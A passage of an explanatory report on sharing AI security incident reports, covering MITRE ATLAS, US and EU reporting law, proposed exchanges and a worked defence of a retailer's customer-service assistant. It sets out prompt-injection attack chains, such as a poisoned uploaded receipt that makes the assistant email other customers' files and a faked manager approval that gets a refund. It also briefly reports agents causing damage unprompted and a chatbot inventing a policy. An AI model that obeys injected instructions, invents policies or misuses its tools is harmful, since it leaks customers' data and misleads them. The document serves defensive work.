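These match the main steps of the one-click attack, in which the victim opens a link, the attacker changes the agent's settings, and the commands reach the host computer. Changing the configuration was also one of the most common techniques in the investigation. The report would therefore give a defender worried about that attack a clear description of it but no mitigation for those steps. The CVE number, CVE-2026-25253, would be more immediately useful, because the defender could use it to check whether their version of OpenClaw was affected.

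Users can also report threats to the OpenClaw project. The project says it reviews new submissions to its threat model within 48 hours, then checks whether the attack is feasible and assigns it an ATLAS mapping. OpenClaw's maintainers know the software better than MITRE does, but a company that runs a different agent is unlikely to follow their documentation.

### Is two weeks fast enough?

MITRE published its report six to 15 days after the dates it gives for the cases. The attacks were much faster. According to the report, the one-click attack took milliseconds, and the poisoned skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The researchers had exploited weaknesses in the skill registry to make the skill look trustworthy, so that number may not represent 4,000 people who chose to install it. Both timings come from demonstrations, which don't show how long a criminal would need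 to prepare.

A report of an attack could not reach other defenders within milliseconds, but it could still help them if attackers kept using the same method for weeks or months, as they did in the ShadowRay campaign. A warning 15 days after those attacks began would have left more than six months to protect other Ray users.

However, the OpenClaw researchers wanted people to know what they had found, and MITRE could begin work as soon as they published it. ShadowRay's attackers had no reason to announce themselves, so somebody had to notice the intrusions and then decide to tell others. Monthly releases and rapid response reports can shorten the time MITRE takes after that, but they don't help if a victim notices an attack and doesn't report it.

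## Why do organisations withhold reports, and what would make them share?

Most of the benefit of reporting an attack goes to others, while the organisation that reports it has to pay for staff time and legal advice and risks lawsuits, questions from regulators and lost customers. Governments can reduce these expenses and risks or penalise organisations that don't report, and an exchange can offer contributors something in return.

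### Why a useful report may not be worth making

Suppose the company whose email assistant forwarded private messages to an attacker is deciding whether to report the incident. Ten other companies run similar assistants. Each has a 5% chance of suffering the same attack in the next year, which would cost it $1 million. A good report would cut that chance to 2%, saving each company an expected $30,000, or $300,000 across all ten.

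The reporter would spend $20,000 on staff and lawyers. There is also a 2% chance that the report leads to lawsuits and lost customers costing $4 million, which adds an expected $80,000. Reporting therefore costs the company $100,000 and gains it nothing, even though the other companies would gain three times as much. (All these numbers are invented.)

Legal protection might reduce the chance of the $4 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. The expected cost of reporting would fall to $40,000, but the company would still be better off staying quiet. It needs a benefit too, such as access to other companies' reports. Sharing pays when:

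reports gained by contributing × value of each report > cost of contributing

If each report the company receives is also worth $30,000, it must receive four to justify making one of its own, or only two with legal protection. This works only if the exchange withholds reports from companies that don't contribute, because a company that would receive them anyway gains nothing by contributing.

### What the economic models predict

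Firms may withhold information even when sharing it costs nothing. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that can benefit from one another's security spending. In the model, sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security at lower cost, but each firm is tempted to use the others' information and withhold its own.

A simplified version shows why. Two firms each want $100,000 worth of protection. If one firm shares what it learns, the other gets protection worth a quarter of the first firm's spending. When both share, each needs to spend only $80,000, because a quarter of the other firm's spending provides the remaining $20,000 worth of protection. The table gives each firm's spending for the four combinations of sharing and not sharing.

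| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A shares | A: $80,000; B: $80,000 | A: $100,000; B: $75,000 |
| Firm A withholds | A: $75,000; B: $100,000 | A: $100,000; B: $100,000 |

If B shares, A saves $5,000 by withholding. Without A's help, B spends more and so has more to pass on to A. If B withholds, A spends $100,000 whether or not it shares. So A never loses by withholding, and neither does B, but both would be better off if both shared.

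In this version, sharing makes protection cheaper but doesn't increase it. In the full model, security can rise or fall, depending on how a firm's own spending and the shared information combine to reduce the chance of a breach. Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing arrangements need incentives to stop firms from free-riding.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) added competition for customers to the analysis in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, information a firm shares can leak and damage its business, but better security also increases demand and eases price competition. They found that sharing is more valuable to larger firms and in industries where products are close substitutes. The second result is surprising because close rivals might seem to have the most reason to keep secrets from each other.

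Sharing leads firms to spend less on security in the first model, but in the second, more sharing leads to more spending, and vice versa. Which model fits better probably depends on the report. A web address to block can replace some of the recipient's own research. A report of a prompt injection with no complete fix may require the recipient to redesign its system, so the second model seems closer for many attacks on AI. Both models predate modern AI, and because they are theoretical, they can't show how often companies withhold reports.

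According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, cloud providers don't comprehensively disclose flaws that require no fix from customers. In 2024 Microsoft and Google said they would issue CVEs for critical flaws, but each provider decides which flaws are critical, and therefore what the public learns. There is no system for checking whether a flaw in one provider's cloud also affects the others, even though they may use the same open-source components. For example, a flaw that researchers found in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit in 2025 affected customers whichever cloud they used.

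### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US attempt to make sharing less risky. It is often called CISA 2015, but is separate from CISA, the government agency. According to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, a company that reported a weakness before the Act risked exposing trade secrets, attracting antitrust scrutiny or facing shareholder lawsuits.

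The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and with each other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that follow the Act's rules are protected from antitrust claims and other liability for sharing, and the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. CISA adds that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege and that regulators can't use the information in enforcement. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that the Act also requires federal agencies to share what they know with companies.

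The Act covers private exchanges as well as reports to the government, so it could probably protect a company that sends a report to MITRE for anonymised sharing. But it doesn't protect the company from the consequences of the attack itself. If the email assistant leaked customers' messages, those customers could still sue over the leak or move to a competitor.

### Do prompts, outputs and agent logs count as indicators?

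The Act doesn't mention AI. Its definition of an indicator is broader than the usual one, which covers only traces such as hashes and addresses. The Act's definition includes information needed to describe or identify a vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm from an incident. Much, but not all, of the evidence from an attack on AI could therefore qualify. The assessments below are interpretations of the Act's text, not court rulings.

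| Material | Why it might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Injected prompt | It shows how the attacker defeated a security control | A prompt that only produces offensive answers may not threaten the security of any system |
| Model output | It shows what the attacker stole or where the model sent it | A harmful answer may have no connection to a security threat |
| Agent log | It shows the order of the attack and the commands the agent ran | Much of it may be unnecessary to describe the attack, and it may contain personal data |
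| Pattern of queries | It suggests that someone is trying to copy the model | The Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer agreement |

In the email assistant case, the hidden instructions, the command that forwarded the messages and the attacker's address have a strong claim to protection, but the messages themselves don't. The Act requires a company to remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. Sharing the whole log would therefore be risky, and having somebody check it first makes reporting more work. Protection is harder to claim when an agent causes damage with no attacker behind it, as happened in several 2026 incidents, because the Act is about unauthorised efforts to harm a system or its data.

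Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that there was a good argument that existing legal definitions cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on another model's answers. The CNAS article he co-wrote proposes protecting companies that share unusual query patterns and signs of coordinated extraction.

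Uncertainty can discourage sharing even if a court would eventually side with the company. The government's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. Clear official examples of which parts of a prompt or log qualify might help as much as a new definition, and the government could publish them without waiting for Congress.

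### Is the Act still in force?

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress extended it again. Congress passed it for ten years and has since let it lapse twice.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
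| To 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September |

In early December, The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that negotiators were discussing another stopgap funding bill, to last until late March. That bill could also extend the Act, as the September one did. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want Congress to keep a provision in the House's defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI.

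Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants it to include a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. That dispute has little to do with threat intelligence, so better evidence about the benefits of sharing may not settle it.

Nobody seems to know how much the lapses reduced sharing. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's guess that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. In October 2026 Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. Both could be right, because short-term extensions had kept the protections in force for most of the year. Comparing the number of reports before and during the six-week lapse would be a better test.

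Daniel also said the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing. If so, the problem could be worse for AI than for ordinary cybersecurity, because many AI companies are new to these exchanges. Unlike established members, they don't already have contracts and working relationships, and they have to persuade their lawyers that joining is worthwhile under a law that could expire within weeks.

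### What the law requires companies to report

Sharing under the 2015 Act is voluntary, but the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require some companies to report serious AI incidents. These reports are mainly meant to inform authorities, although the authorities may issue warnings or publish summaries.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | What other defenders see |
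|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to the national market surveillance authority | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days in general, ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No routine distribution |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | No routine distribution |
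| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | Annual reports at most |

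These duties haven't all taken effect. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. In the EU, the duty for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but amendments have postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets more specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

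Most of the attacks described earlier would probably fall outside these laws. EchoLeak exposed a route to companies' data, but nobody died or was injured, so it wouldn't have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The Shanghai tax fraud caused a large financial loss, but the EU's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm a person is who they claim to be. A company could follow these laws and still not report an attack that many others needed to know about.

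Penalties also have a limited effect if authorities are unlikely to learn of an incident. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If reporting costs a company $100,000, as in the first example, the maximum penalty outweighs that cost only if the chance of paying it is above 10%. A strict duty to report might encourage companies to keep fewer records. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring companies to keep logs, but the logs would be expensive to store and might expose private data if an attacker stole them.

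A broader US reporting duty, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), is still waiting for its final rules. The act covers sectors such as banking, energy and healthcare. Its proposed rule would give companies 72 hours to report a significant cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* puts the number of affected organisations at about 316,000. The White House has been reviewing the final rule since 1 October 2026. CIRCIA isn't specifically about AI, but an attack on a bank's AI assistant could fall under it if the attack did enough damage.

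The Congressional Research Service contrasts CIRCIA's occasional, one-way reports with the continuous exchange in all directions that the 2015 Act supports. The two complement each other because mandatory reports can reveal incidents that victims would have hidden, and voluntary exchange can warn others before an attack causes enough harm that the victim must report it.

Another option is to investigate major incidents without trying to punish anyone. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed National Cyber and AI Investigations Board that would look for causes and recommend improvements. Its findings could not create civil or criminal liability, which might make companies more willing to cooperate. But the board would examine only major incidents, so it would miss many smaller ones that defenders could learn from.

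### The AI-ISAC, Gold Eagle and SAFE

Since July 2025, the US government and industry have proposed three exchanges related to AI security. They have different operators and would collect different information.

| | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House clearinghouse, July 2026 | Proposal from NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, August 2026 |
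| Operator | Government-led, under the Department of Homeland Security | Several federal departments | An independent body representing the AI industry and its users |
| Members | Critical infrastructure sectors, with AI security agencies involved | AI and security companies, open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies | Organisations across the AI industry; the alliance has more than 120 |
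| Contents | Threats to AI security | Software vulnerabilities, including those that advanced AI finds | AI security incidents, operational failures and near misses |
| Current state | Planned, with no sign that it has opened | Launched, with participants not named | Draft principles and an open call for proposals |

The AI-ISAC would work much like FS-ISAC, the financial sector's exchange. In March 2026 CNAS still discussed it as part of the government's plans and warned that the uncertain future of the 2015 Act made such projects harder to set up. Most existing ISACs serve one industry, but a company's AI system can be used by a bank, a hospital or a power company. An AI-ISAC would therefore have to work with the existing centres or compete with them for reports.

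Gold Eagle is meant to handle the large number of software flaws that AI models can now find. Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that government and industry engineers will check the flaws, decide which are most urgent and fix them. Coordination should stop several teams from working on the same flaw. But Gold Eagle may be a poor fit for a company reporting an indirect prompt injection, which engineers often can't patch.

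Accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle. Gold names the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* lists the agencies that President Trump's June order told to set it up: the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. Both accounts could be right, because the agencies that set up an exchange may not be the ones that operate it. A company would still need to know who can see its report before sending one.

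SAFE is the closest of the three to the incident sharing that ATLAS users need. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a scheme in which members would report incidents confidentially and notify affected organisations promptly. Reviews would cover the model, its tools, its operators and its suppliers. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and secure settings for anyone to use. Its draft principles bar any one vendor from controlling the findings, which is important because the project began with a chip maker's alliance.

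Including near misses could make reporting much cheaper, because a near miss leaves no injured customers who could sue. If the company in the first example had stopped the email attack in time, its cost of reporting might be only the $20,000 for staff and lawyers. One useful report in return, worth $30,000, would then make sharing worthwhile. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that he expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an account of an agent that tests a boundary and fails.

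SAFE could still have a free-rider problem if it gives all its guidance to everyone. It might solve this by publishing finished guidance but reserving early reports for contributors. But small organisations would then wait longer for warnings, and they may be the least able to discover an attack themselves.

### Should reports be public, private or government-run?

The best argument for open publication is that it can reach every defender, including those who don't know they need the information. A small company using a common AI assistant may not belong to any threat-sharing exchange. Public records also let outsiders correct mistakes and see which attacks have real victims. If attackers already know a method, keeping it secret mainly hurts defenders.

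The objection to sharing detailed reports is that they can also teach attackers. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used AI agents to find new techniques in security research, link them to known cybersecurity frameworks and test them against security products. The case shows that at least one attacker used published research systematically, but not whether the attacker would have found the techniques anyway or whether the research did more harm than good.

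Whether publication reduces the number of victims depends on how many defenders respond and how much it helps attackers. Suppose a fraction *f* of exposed organisations protect themselves after a report, and the chance of a successful attack on each of the others is multiplied by *m*. The expected number of victims falls only if:

(1 − *f*) × *m* < 1

If 40% of those at risk protect themselves after a report is published, publication reduces the number of victims as long as attacks on the rest become less than about 1.67 times as likely. If only 10% do, the limit is about 1.11. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw can often wait for an update before publishing, so defenders can respond more easily. An attack on AI may have no complete fix to wait for, so publishing a working prompt is riskier than describing the technique and explaining how to limit what a compromised model can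 do.

Closed groups can share sensitive details before an attack becomes public, and members may speak more freely to people they trust. In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, Brown (2026) describes such an exchange at the Cyber Threat Alliance. His company, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week. In return, it receives other members' indicators and some of their research before publication, so its analysts can compare the findings with their own network traffic. Brown is writing as a member on the Alliance's website, and he gives no figures for attacks prevented.

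Closed groups can fail people outside them. In May 2000 a financial industry group learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the US government but didn't directly alert the relevant agencies. CNAS says it eventually reached an estimated 10% of all internet-connected devices. A direct warning might not have prevented that, but it would have given the agencies more time. Groups that require members to contribute also tend to exclude organisations with little to offer, such as a school that buys an AI assistant but has no security team.

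A government-run exchange can connect industries and combine companies' reports with intelligence that no company could collect. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) makes this case for the most capable AI models and warns that knowledge of how hostile groups seek to misuse AI remains classified. A government can also warn the school and other organisations that would never join a private group.

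Her account also shows why companies might hesitate to share reports. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak. Access returned on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. Reports of jailbreaks would be useful to an exchange, but a developer may not volunteer one if it could lose access to its market as a result. The 2015 Act's limit on regulatory use offers some protection, though lawyers might reasonably ask whether it would cover an order like this one.

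Government exchanges also need enough staff to act on the reports they receive. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts, which he attributed to reduced staffing and funding. A company that sends a report and hears nothing back has little reason to send another, even with full legal protection.

An organisation can share different parts of a report through different channels. The owner of the email assistant could publish the technique and advise others to remove their assistants' permission to send mail. It could give the working prompt to a closed group that will test defences against it, and send the attacker's address to CISA. This would limit how much the public report helps attackers while still warning people outside the group, but the owner would have to prepare three versions of the report.

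## What do defenders do differently with shared records?

Defenders can use shared records to find weaknesses in their own systems, choose controls and test whether those controls work. ATLAS and OWASP describe attacks in general terms, so most of the effort goes into working out what they mean for one particular system. Suppose an online furniture retailer has a customer-service assistant, built on a language model that it rents from a provider. The assistant looks up answers in a document store, sends email and issues refunds. (The retailer and all the figures about it are invented.)

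### What the assistant can reach

The team begins by drawing what goes into the assistant and what the assistant can do.

```
signed-in customer --- chat messages ----> ASSISTANT
document store ------- search results ---> ASSISTANT

ASSISTANT --- send email -----> any address
ASSISTANT --- issue refund ---> payment system
```

It then lists who can put text into each part, and compares the assistant's permissions with what its job requires.

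| Part | Who can add text | What the assistant can do now | What its job requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Any signed-in customer | Read it | Read it |
| Staff policies in the store | Staff | Read them all | Read them all |
| Customers' files in the store, such as receipts and photos | Any signed-in customer | Read every customer's files | Read the current customer's files |
| Email | – | Write to any address | Write to the current customer |
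| Refunds | – | Refund up to $500 on any order | Make small refunds on the current customer's orders |

The last three rows show access that the retailer doesn't need and an attacker could use. The assistant also has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. McKerchar points out in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that such an agent follows injected instructions with the user's privileges while the user sees nothing. The retailer is worse off because its assistant can read files that the customer in the chat has no right to see.

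### Finding risks with the OWASP lists

Using the table, the team goes through both OWASP Top 10s. Prompt Injection applies to the chat and to customers' files. Sensitive Information Disclosure applies because one customer's receipts could reach another. Excessive Agency covers the unnecessary email and refund permissions, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers a store that any customer can add to. In the agentic list, Tool Misuse and Exploitation clearly applies. The team rules out Memory and Context Poisoning because the assistant doesn't keep notes between conversations, and it records that reason.

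The lists also cover a problem that can occur without an attacker. Air Canada's chatbot made up a policy on bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer it had misled, according to OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025). The retailer's assistant could likewise promise a refund the shop's policy doesn't allow. A team that used only ATLAS would probably miss this risk.

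OWASP (2026) maps the risks in its latest LLM list to ATLAS, which gives the team a starting point for looking up techniques. The mappings can't show which techniques would work against this assistant, so the team has to write out the attacks itself.

### Writing two attacks with ATLAS

In the first attack, a thief steals customers' files by email. In the second, a dishonest customer talks the assistant into giving a refund. The retailer chooses the techniques itself, as any team doing this would.

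| Step | Email theft | Refund fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a customer account (Establish Accounts, AML.T0021) | Reads the retailer's engineering blog to learn how the assistant handles refunds (Technical Blogs, AML.T0000.002) |
| 2 | Uploads a "receipt" full of words about late deliveries, with hidden instructions (RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070) | Buys a sofa, then tells the assistant that a manager has approved a refund without a return (LLM Prompt Injection: Direct) |
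| 3 | Waits for another customer to ask about a late delivery, so that the assistant finds the file and obeys it (LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect) | Gets the assistant to call the refund tool (AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053) |
| 4 | Has the assistant collect that customer's files (AI Agent Tools, AML.T0085.001) | Keeps the money and the sofa (Financial Harm) |
| 5 | Has the assistant email the files out (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation) | – |

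Writing down the steps of the email theft shows the team that it could interrupt the attack when the thief uploads the file, when the search returns that file to a stranger, or when the assistant tries to send the email. If the team had only the label "Prompt Injection", it might have thought only about filtering chat messages. The theft doesn't need a suspicious chat message, since the victim asks an ordinary question about a delivery.

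### Which attack comes first?

The team scores each attack on maturity, exposure and damage, then multiplies the scores. Maturity is 1 for Feasible, 2 for Demonstrated and 3 for Realized. Exposure runs from 1 to 3. For damage, the team uses the 1-to-4 severity scale in OWASP's incident guide, where the worst of several kinds of harm sets the score.

| Attack | Maturity | Exposure | Damage | Score |
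|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email theft | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Refund fraud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both attacks get 2 for maturity because they depend on getting an agent to use its tools. PromptRiskDB lists AI Agent Tool Invocation as Demonstrated, and its *AI Agent Tools* gives the same level for collecting data through an agent's tools. The team could have used the lowest level among an attack's steps, but MITRE grades Technical Blogs only Feasible. The refund fraud would then have scored lower because one of its steps is reading a blog, even though there is little doubt that someone can do that.

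Email theft scores higher than refund fraud on exposure because a single uploaded file could reach everyone who asks about a late delivery. A refund fraudster has to pay for an order first, and refunds go back to the card used. Refund fraud also does less damage, at most $500 each time, while a leak of customers' files could lead to regulatory action and lawsuits.

The scales are only rough orderings, so a score of 24 doesn't mean that email theft is three times as dangerous as the refund attack, but they are good enough to rank the two. If a criminal used the refund method somewhere and MITRE raised the technique to Realized, the refund attack's score would rise to 12 and still be the lower one. PromptRiskDB publishes its own priority scores (e.g. 193 for AI Agent Tool Invocation), but a general score can't reflect the retailer's $500 limit or its open document store.

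### Choosing mitigations

The team looks up the mitigations that MITRE links to the techniques and works out what each would change.

| Mitigation | Change to the assistant | Effect on email theft | Effect on refund fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions inherited from the user (AML.M0028) | Search returns only staff policies and the current customer's files | The thief's file no longer turns up in other people's conversations | None, as the fraudster uses their own order |
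| Least privilege for the agent (AML.M0026) | Email goes only to the customer's confirmed address, and the refund limit falls to $50 | The assistant can't send files to the thief from someone else's conversation | Cuts the loss from each attempt by 90% |
| Limits on tools after reading untrusted data | The assistant can draft but not send email once it has read a customer's file | Stops the email unless a person sends it | None if the limit covers only files |
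| Human approval | Staff approve refunds above $50 | None | Staff can check whether a manager really agreed |
| Logging (AML.M0024) | The system records every tool call | Helps the team notice and investigate | Helps the team notice and investigate |

MITRE suggested some of the same measures after its OpenClaw investigation. The team has to restrict both the email addresses and the search. If it restricted only the addresses, the thief could sign in as a customer, ask for other people's files and receive them at the thief's own confirmed address.

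The team can apply the limit on untrusted data strictly to files, but not to customers' chat messages. Although those messages are also untrusted, the assistant could never issue a refund if reading one disabled its tools. The team therefore has to control refunds in other ways.

Those checks should run outside the model. According to PromptRiskDB, MITRE's mitigation for validating an agent's inputs and outputs (AML.M0033) specifies this. For example, the payment system could take the customer's identity from the login and refuse any refund on someone else's order, whatever the assistant requests. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends using the identities of both the agent and the user to check every tool call against a written policy before it runs. It also recommends rate limits, in case an agent gets stuck in a loop. Segmentation (AML.M0032) would go further by splitting the assistant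 into separate parts. One part could read uploaded files and pass on only an order number and a date, leaving no room for hidden instructions, while another handled the email.

Human approval takes staff time, so the threshold matters. If the assistant issues 400 refunds a day, 40 of them above a $50 threshold, and each check takes three minutes, staff spend two hours a day on approvals. Checking every refund would take 20 hours, and people who approve hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them. A fraudster could stay under the threshold by making repeated $49 claims, so the retailer also needs a monthly limit for each customer.

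### From a technique to a detection

Changing the document store's permissions might take weeks. In the meantime, the team can try to detect the email theft. Watching the emails alone won't work well, because data theft through an agent's tools can look like normal tool use, as CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* warns. The suspicious part is the combination of a stranger's file and an outside address. To see both, the logs must contain:

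- the session and the signed-in customer
- every file that the search returned, and who uploaded it
- every attempt to send email, with the recipient and the text
- the model version and settings, so that the team can try to reproduce the attack

OWASP recommends putting records like these in the same system as the organisation's other security logs. It also warns that stored prompts may contain private information, so the retailer should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

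The first version of the rule is short:

```
each time the assistant tries to send an email:
    files = customer-uploaded files read earlier in this session
    if files is not empty
       and the recipient is not the customer's confirmed address:
        hold the email
        alert the security team with the session, files and recipient
```

This rule will often flag harmless requests. A customer might upload a receipt and ask the assistant to forward it to an insurer, or give a new address without having confirmed it. Suppose these cases produce 12 alerts a day, or 360 in a 30-day month, and a real attack happens once a month. Only one alert in 361, about 0.3%, is real, and staff will soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

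The team could narrow the rule to sessions where a different customer had uploaded at least one of the files. If that leaves one false alarm a day, about one alert in 31 is real, which a small team can manage. But the narrower rule misses a thief who uploads a file and then triggers it in their own session. The retailer might use the narrow rule to wake someone at night and review the other cases once a week.

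The team needs to test both the rule and the whole system. It can test the rule with fake log entries. The rule should raise an alert for an entry with a stranger's file and an outside address, but not for one where the assistant sends a customer's own receipt to their confirmed address. To test the whole system, the team makes a copy with fake customers and uploads a file that tells the assistant to email a harmless marker phrase to an address the retailer owns. The team then asks the assistant about late deliveries 30 times. If the assistant obeys the file six times, there should be six alerts. If it never obeys, the run doesn't test the rule, so the team also needs the fake log entries.

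Passing both tests wouldn't mean the retailer had covered the technique. A thief could copy EchoLeak and have the assistant put the data in an image's web address, and the rule would miss the theft because the data wouldn't leave by email. In a study of 144 detection rules for Windows logs, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense likewise found that mapping rules to ATT&CK techniques doesn't show how deep or good the coverage is.

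OWASP's guide also has example rules, including one that raises an alert when a single network address fails more than 50 content checks in ten minutes. That would help against someone who sends many jailbreaks through the chat, but the thief needs only one upload. The guide suggests storing hashes of malicious prompts to detect variations on them. Ordinary hashes can't do this because any change to a prompt changes its hash, which is why attackers can easily evade file hashes too. The guide also suggests software that compares the meaning of prompts, which is more promising for reworded attacks.

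### Threat emulation and what MITRE has released

Threat emulation means testing defences by reproducing the documented techniques of real attackers. The late-delivery test is a small example. Larger teams automate these tests so they can repeat them whenever the system changes. This is especially useful for the retailer, whose provider may update the model without being asked.

Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and playbooks that MITRE's Secure AI project has been developing for emulating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The project wrote the supporting code for Ansible, a tool that carries out setup and other tasks from instructions in text files. The Ansible version lets a tester choose which model to attack, so the retailer could run the same injections against its current model and a proposed replacement, then compare how often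 they succeeded against each.

The code was still unreleased in May 2026. Cunningham and Dotter said that MITRE planned to publish it on GitHub and build it into Caldera through new plugins, but MITRE doesn't appear to have done either since. Caldera, which MITRE describes as a platform for automating adversary emulation, has a central server that sends commands to test machines, and plugins add more attacks and features.

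In early 2023 MITRE released two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, which add ATLAS techniques and profiles of attackers to Caldera. MITRE's *CALDERA + ATLAS* packages the plugins with sample machine learning services to practise on. But Arsenal's code had last changed in August 2023, according to a May 2024 snapshot from Ecosyste.ms. That was two years before ATLAS gained most of its techniques for agents, so the retailer shouldn't expect a ready-made version of either attack.

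OWASP has released FinBot, a simulated financial services application that people can attack for practice. The retailer's staff could use it to learn how an agent that can move money goes wrong. They would still have to test their own assistant to find out whether the same attacks work on it.

### What the incident response guide adds

Suppose the rule raises an alert and a real customer's files have already gone out. Under an ordinary response plan, the team contains the attack, removes its cause, restores the service and learns from what happened. OWASP's incident guide follows the same cycle, which comes from NIST, and is meant to supplement existing plans with advice on diagnosis, scope and evidence.

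For diagnosis, OWASP divides an AI system into four layers: the model, the implementation (code and data pipelines), the underlying computers, and the live inputs and outputs. Each layer has separate warning signs for AI attacks and conventional ones. In the retailer's case, someone might have stolen the password for the mail account, or the assistant might have followed instructions in a file. Changing the password would help only if it had been stolen.

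The scope of an AI incident includes the decisions the system influenced as well as the machines involved, so the team should find every session in which the assistant read the thief's file. The assistant may have emailed other customers' documents, issued refunds or given wrong advice in those sessions.

OWASP scores severity by the worst harm, so a serious data leak makes the incident critical even if the assistant otherwise works normally. Its example targets for a critical incident are to contain it within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and recover within eight. The retailer could meet the first target by turning off email and refunds and leaving the assistant to answer questions. It could also delete the file from the store and the search index within four hours. But the model would still be open to the next injection, so the retailer can't fully remove the cause without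 changing the permissions.

Much of the guide's advice on removal is for organisations that control the model. It recommends retraining the model, verifying its files and cleaning the training data, none of which the retailer can do with a model it rents. The advice on staffing is more useful to a small firm. For companies with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a group of five to seven people, most of whom also have other jobs, including someone who can reproduce malicious prompts. After an incident, OWASP recommends removing identifying details from the findings and sharing them with MITRE, OWASP or an ISAC.

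The guide dates from July 2025 and uses that year's risk numbers, so its "LLM06" is Excessive Agency, not Unbounded Consumption.

The retailer could also consult the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). According to the reading list *Incident Response*, it has playbooks in a standard format for response procedures, covering several attacks, including prompt injection and poisoned document stores. It also covers which evidence to preserve, such as system prompts, raw outputs and records of tool use. A team that wants steps to follow during an attack may find it more practical than OWASP's guide.

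### Does a shared report concern this assistant?

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, software and other components in an AI system, with their versions and suppliers. OWASP recommends generating one automatically whenever the organisation builds the system, and again after an incident. Without this list, staff who receive a warning about a component may have to search code and ask colleagues whether anyone uses it.

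The table shows how the retailer would handle four invented reports.

| Shared report | What the inventory shows | Does it concern the retailer? |
|---|---|---|
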